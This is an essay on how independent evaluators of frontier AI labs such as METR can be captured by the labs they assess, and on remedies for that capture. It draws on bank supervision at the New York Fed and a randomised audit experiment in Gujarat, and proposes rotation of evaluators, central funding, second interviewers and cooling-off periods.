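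A law could remove that dependence. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, evaluators would probably not arrive before the middle of 2028. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act, neither of which is law, would also create a federal regulator and set up evaluations.

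Evaluators with a legal right to be on a lab's premises could publish a harsh finding without risking being removed. They could still be captured by the lab, as bank supervisors have sometimes been captured by the banks they oversee.

### How capture works

Capture rarely requires a bribe, because an overseer who depends on a company's goodwill for access can soften a finding and sincerely believe that this serves the public. Suppose interviewers expect eight more rounds at a lab and think a harsh finding would raise their chance of losing access by 20 percentage points. They would lose an average of 1.6 rounds of information by publishing it. If the finding seems less important than what they would learn in those rounds, they tone it down. The same reasoning applies in nearly every later round, so they may never publish a harsh finding.

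Career prospects can have a similar effect, because evaluators may later want to work for the company they examine. Friendship makes it unpleasant to accuse someone, even when no job is at stake. A shared outlook is harder to notice. If interviewers and lab staff read the same essays and worry about the same scenarios, both may overlook the same danger, and rules about money or jobs wouldn't prevent that.

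The best-documented example is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong in its supervision. For his 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, Beim interviewed the New York Fed's staff. He found that they were afraid to speak up, the search for consensus weakened concerns, and supervisors deferred to the banks. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of their starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak their minds.

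Beim's report is also evidence for interviewing staff. He was an outsider asking employees about their own institution, and he heard things that examination files were unlikely to contain. But he had the support of the New York Fed's president, and it is not clear how much changed afterwards.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and in September 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*.

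In one episode, the examiners prepared to question Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that the senior supervisor considered legal but shady. At the meeting they raised the matter only mildly, though nobody had ordered them to hold back. They had been critical among themselves but became polite in front of the bankers they dealt with every week.

The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it had fired Segarra for poor performance, not for raising concerns. Courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling why she was fired. Excerpts that journalists chose from one examiner's recordings cannot show how the whole institution behaved. But the tone changed between the preparation and the meeting, whichever account of the firing is right.

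Interviewers at an AI lab can guard against this with little effort. They can write down their hardest questions before a meeting with managers, then have a colleague who was not there check whether they asked them. They can also let any member of the team publish a dissent. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* notes that METR's team at Anthropic was not unanimous about the company's rate of progress in 2026. Readers learned more from that disagreement than they would have from a forced consensus.

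### METR's own disclosures

METR has published more about the pressures on it than most overseers do. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that its work relied on strong relationships with the companies and that this affected the process. It offered the companies a silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

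Careful evaluators should not publish claims they cannot defend, but they might apply that last rule only to unflattering claims. If METR published flattering claims on equally weak evidence, the report would favour the companies even though each omission was defensible. An interview programme could check for this by logging every claim it drops, the reason, and whether the claim was good or bad for the lab. An outsider could then review the log.

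The companies had no right to approve that report, although they had approved some of METR's earlier ones. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict of interest review the person's work. Such a review can catch a biased calculation but is much less useful for interviews, because a reviewer who wasn't there can't tell which follow-up question the interviewer chose not to ask. Interviewers should therefore stop interviewing a lab's staff as soon as they start talking to the lab about a job.

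Redactions were a bigger problem. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. This right was much broader than the one it announced in October, two months into the assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. The missing items included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

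Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that outsiders would find METR's conclusions harder to verify, but defended the redactions on commercial grounds. This argument is serious, because a full explanation of how one lab doubled its speed might help its rivals do the same. But the lab decides what is too sensitive to publish and also benefits from withholding it. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, and that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

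METR had been more satisfied a year earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. Its next assessment under the October terms will show how much the narrower categories help. Estimates of algorithmic progress, for instance, are not obviously "information about model architectures", so the two sides may disagree about whether they count.

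### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-like access and compared this to placing supervisors inside banks.

Gyges considers social ties the most serious threat to METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

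The second objection concerns money. METR accepts no cash from labs but accepts tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models, and these may be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

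Third, METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot opt out of being examined.

METR can partly answer the objection about money. It says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* describes a less strict earlier policy, under which METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees within certain limits. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any single grant of $10 million. Its reliance on free tokens is easier to criticise, because a lab could make METR's research slower or more expensive by withdrawing them.

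The objection about size applies more to some tasks than others. METR lists at least 25 technical staff, who cannot follow everything several labs do. But 240 interviews a year would need little more than one full-time interviewer, so six people at Anthropic could run a substantial interview programme there if they had the time.

METR's defenders can also point to its published criticisms of Anthropic, which a thoroughly captured evaluator would be unlikely to make. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report inadequate, and later thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold. In October 2026 it called another part of Anthropic's reporting "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

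Still, METR agreed in at least four reviews that the risk it had examined was low. An honest evaluator would have agreed if the risk really was low, and so would a captured one that let itself criticise methods but not conclusions. METR has therefore shown that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but not that it would call a model too dangerous while the company was preparing to release it. Its criticisms so far have probably done Anthropic little harm.

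A better reply is to reduce how much outsiders have to trust METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was expressing her own views, argues that outside investigators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can identify weak investigations, which is hard to do from a verdict alone, and a lab will find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. She adds that outside scientists have different incentives from company staff, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from faster progress.

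Cotra published this argument in September. Six weeks later Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment, so her remedy was largely unavailable for the evidence readers most needed. Her remedy is even harder to apply to interviews, because even a willing lab could not release transcripts without exposing its staff. But interviewers can publish the questions, how they chose interviewees, how many people refused, and, when the groups are large enough, how many gave each answer. A reader could then notice if the team had interviewed only managers or had stopped asking about skipped tests.

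None of these replies addresses Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. A contract could make ending it harder, for example by requiring a year's notice and a public explanation, but only a law could remove that power. Gyges also proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR could do this without permission, and the review would be more convincing than METR's own assurances.

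### Changing who pays the auditor

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide better evidence on remedies. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI companies would under the White House Accord.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in several ways:

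1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant. Independent measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

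Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the false reports came mainly from the incentives and not from a few dishonest people. An AI lab therefore cannot ensure truthful reports just by choosing evaluators of good character.

The plants in the new system received all the changes together, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most or whether the cheapest would work alone. Pollution readings are also easier to check than interviews. A technician can measure the same chimney again a week later, but an employee who has already been interviewed may say less or more the second time.

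Random assignment would have to be adapted for AI labs. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas there are only a few frontier labs and perhaps a handful of organisations that can evaluate them. A new interviewing body also needs security clearance from the lab and time to earn the staff's trust. A reasonable compromise would be to choose a body by lot from a list of qualified ones and assign it to the lab for three years. The interviewers would have time to get to know the lab, and nothing they published would affect their chance of being chosen again.

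### Central funding and second interviewers

Paying interviewers from a central fund would be affordable. If each of six labs needs a team of six interviewers and analysts, and each person costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the total is $14.4 million a year. An amount equal to the $71 million that METR raised in six months would cover almost five years. Labs could contribute under a fixed formula, such as one based on their spending on computing power, and an independent board would distribute the money. The fund could also buy tokens at the normal price, which would end the reliance on donated tokens.

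The labs can still capture a shared fund if they appoint its board or can stop paying. The formula should therefore be binding for several years, and the board should include people whom neither the labs nor their investors chose.

A second interviewer from a different organisation can check the first team's work, as repeated measurements did in Gujarat, by speaking to a random sample of the same people. Suppose a team interviews 60 employees and 12 describe a serious problem, but the team records only six of those accounts. A second interviewer who speaks to 20 of the 60 has about a 92% chance of meeting at least one of the six people whose accounts the team left out. If each of those six is only 50% likely to repeat their account, the chance of hearing at least one is still about two thirds.

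The second interviewer should not know what the first one recorded, and the first should not know which employees will have a second interview. One discrepancy between the two accounts proves little, because the employee may have remembered something new. But if the second interviewer repeatedly hears about problems that are missing from the first team's notes, the programme should replace the first team. Second interviews also help protect against a shared outlook, provided the second interviewer has a different background. For example, a former aviation inspector might ask why nobody practises switching the model off, when an AI researcher might not think to ask.

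The drawback is that more people learn who said what. Both interviewers have to give the same promise of confidentiality, and employees must know before the first interview that a second is possible.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotating interviewers helps keep friendship and habit from weakening their independence. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years. Interviewers at a lab would probably need a shorter limit, because they spend their days talking to staff. If a team of six replaces its two longest-serving members every year, nobody stays longer than three years, and four familiar interviewers remain to introduce the new ones. But rotation achieves little if the replacements come from the same social circle. For example, if METR employees who share an office building with lab staff are replaced by colleagues from the same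 office, the new interviewers may have much the same ties.

Cooling-off periods are meant to keep evaluators from favoring a lab because they hope to work there. Senior American bank examiners must generally wait a year before they take a paid position at a bank they examined. Under a similar rule, an AI evaluator who earns $250,000 and could move to Anthropic at its engineers' reported median of $557,000 would give up about $300,000 by waiting a year, and some good candidates would never apply. The fund could pay part of the difference during the waiting period, which would probably cost less than losing those candidates.

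The prospect of a job can sometimes make an overseer stricter. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found evidence that SEC lawyers who left for law firms defending companies against the agency had tended to be more aggressive in enforcement, perhaps to demonstrate their expertise. An AI evaluator might likewise impress a future employer by finding a flaw in its monitoring. But this incentive applies to technical flaws that a lab wants to know about, and is less likely to encourage an interviewer to report that the lab's executives ignored a warning.

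A waiting period that covers only the monitored lab would still let an interviewer join a competitor, and that can create the opposite bias. An interviewer who hopes to work at OpenAI might be too harsh on Anthropic. It is therefore better to apply the waiting period to all frontier labs and to publish where former interviewers go to work.

### Coaching and company shares

Even a fully independent interviewer can get biased answers if the lab influences the interviewees. A lab can legitimately tell staff which trade secrets to leave out, and a lawyer can explain their rights. Preparation becomes coaching when a manager suggests what the team "should be clear about", or holds a practice interview and corrects the answers.

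Coaching can make interviews less likely to reveal a problem even if nobody lies. In the earlier example, a lab has 1,000 staff, ten of whom know about a problem, and interviewers speak to 60 people at random. If coaching lowers the candour rate from one half to one quarter, the chance that somebody reports the problem falls from 26% to about 14%. Over four rounds with new samples, it falls from 70% to 45%.

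Interviewers can require the lab to send them everything it writes to staff about the interviews. To find out about spoken advice, they have to ask the interviewee, "Has anybody talked to you about what to say here?" If several people use the same unusual phrase, the interviewers should ask what it means and request an example. They can also avoid announcing names and topics in advance, because a manager cannot rehearse 1,000 possible interviewees as easily as 60 named ones.

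Shares are harder to deal with because they can make people cautious without any threat. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in company shares, and a published finding delays a release and lowers the share price by 5%. The engineer loses $100,000 even though nobody has retaliated. Confidentiality does not help, because the finding causes the loss whether or not anyone learns who supplied it.

Employees who own shares can still be honest in interviews. Many would lose far more if the company had a serious accident, and some joined because they care about safety. But when they are unsure whether an odd result matters, they have a financial reason to decide that it does not. Interviewers can reduce this effect by asking what happened before asking how serious it was, and by having people without a stake in the company judge the seriousness.

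Interviewers can also measure how owning shares affects what staff report. If contractors and employees work on the same teams, and 12% of the contractors but 4% of the employees describe a skipped test, share ownership is one possible explanation. Contractors may also see different work or resent their status, so the interviewers would need to compare people with similar jobs and check the test records. Former employees who have sold their shares are also a useful comparison group, although few labs let staff sell whenever they like.
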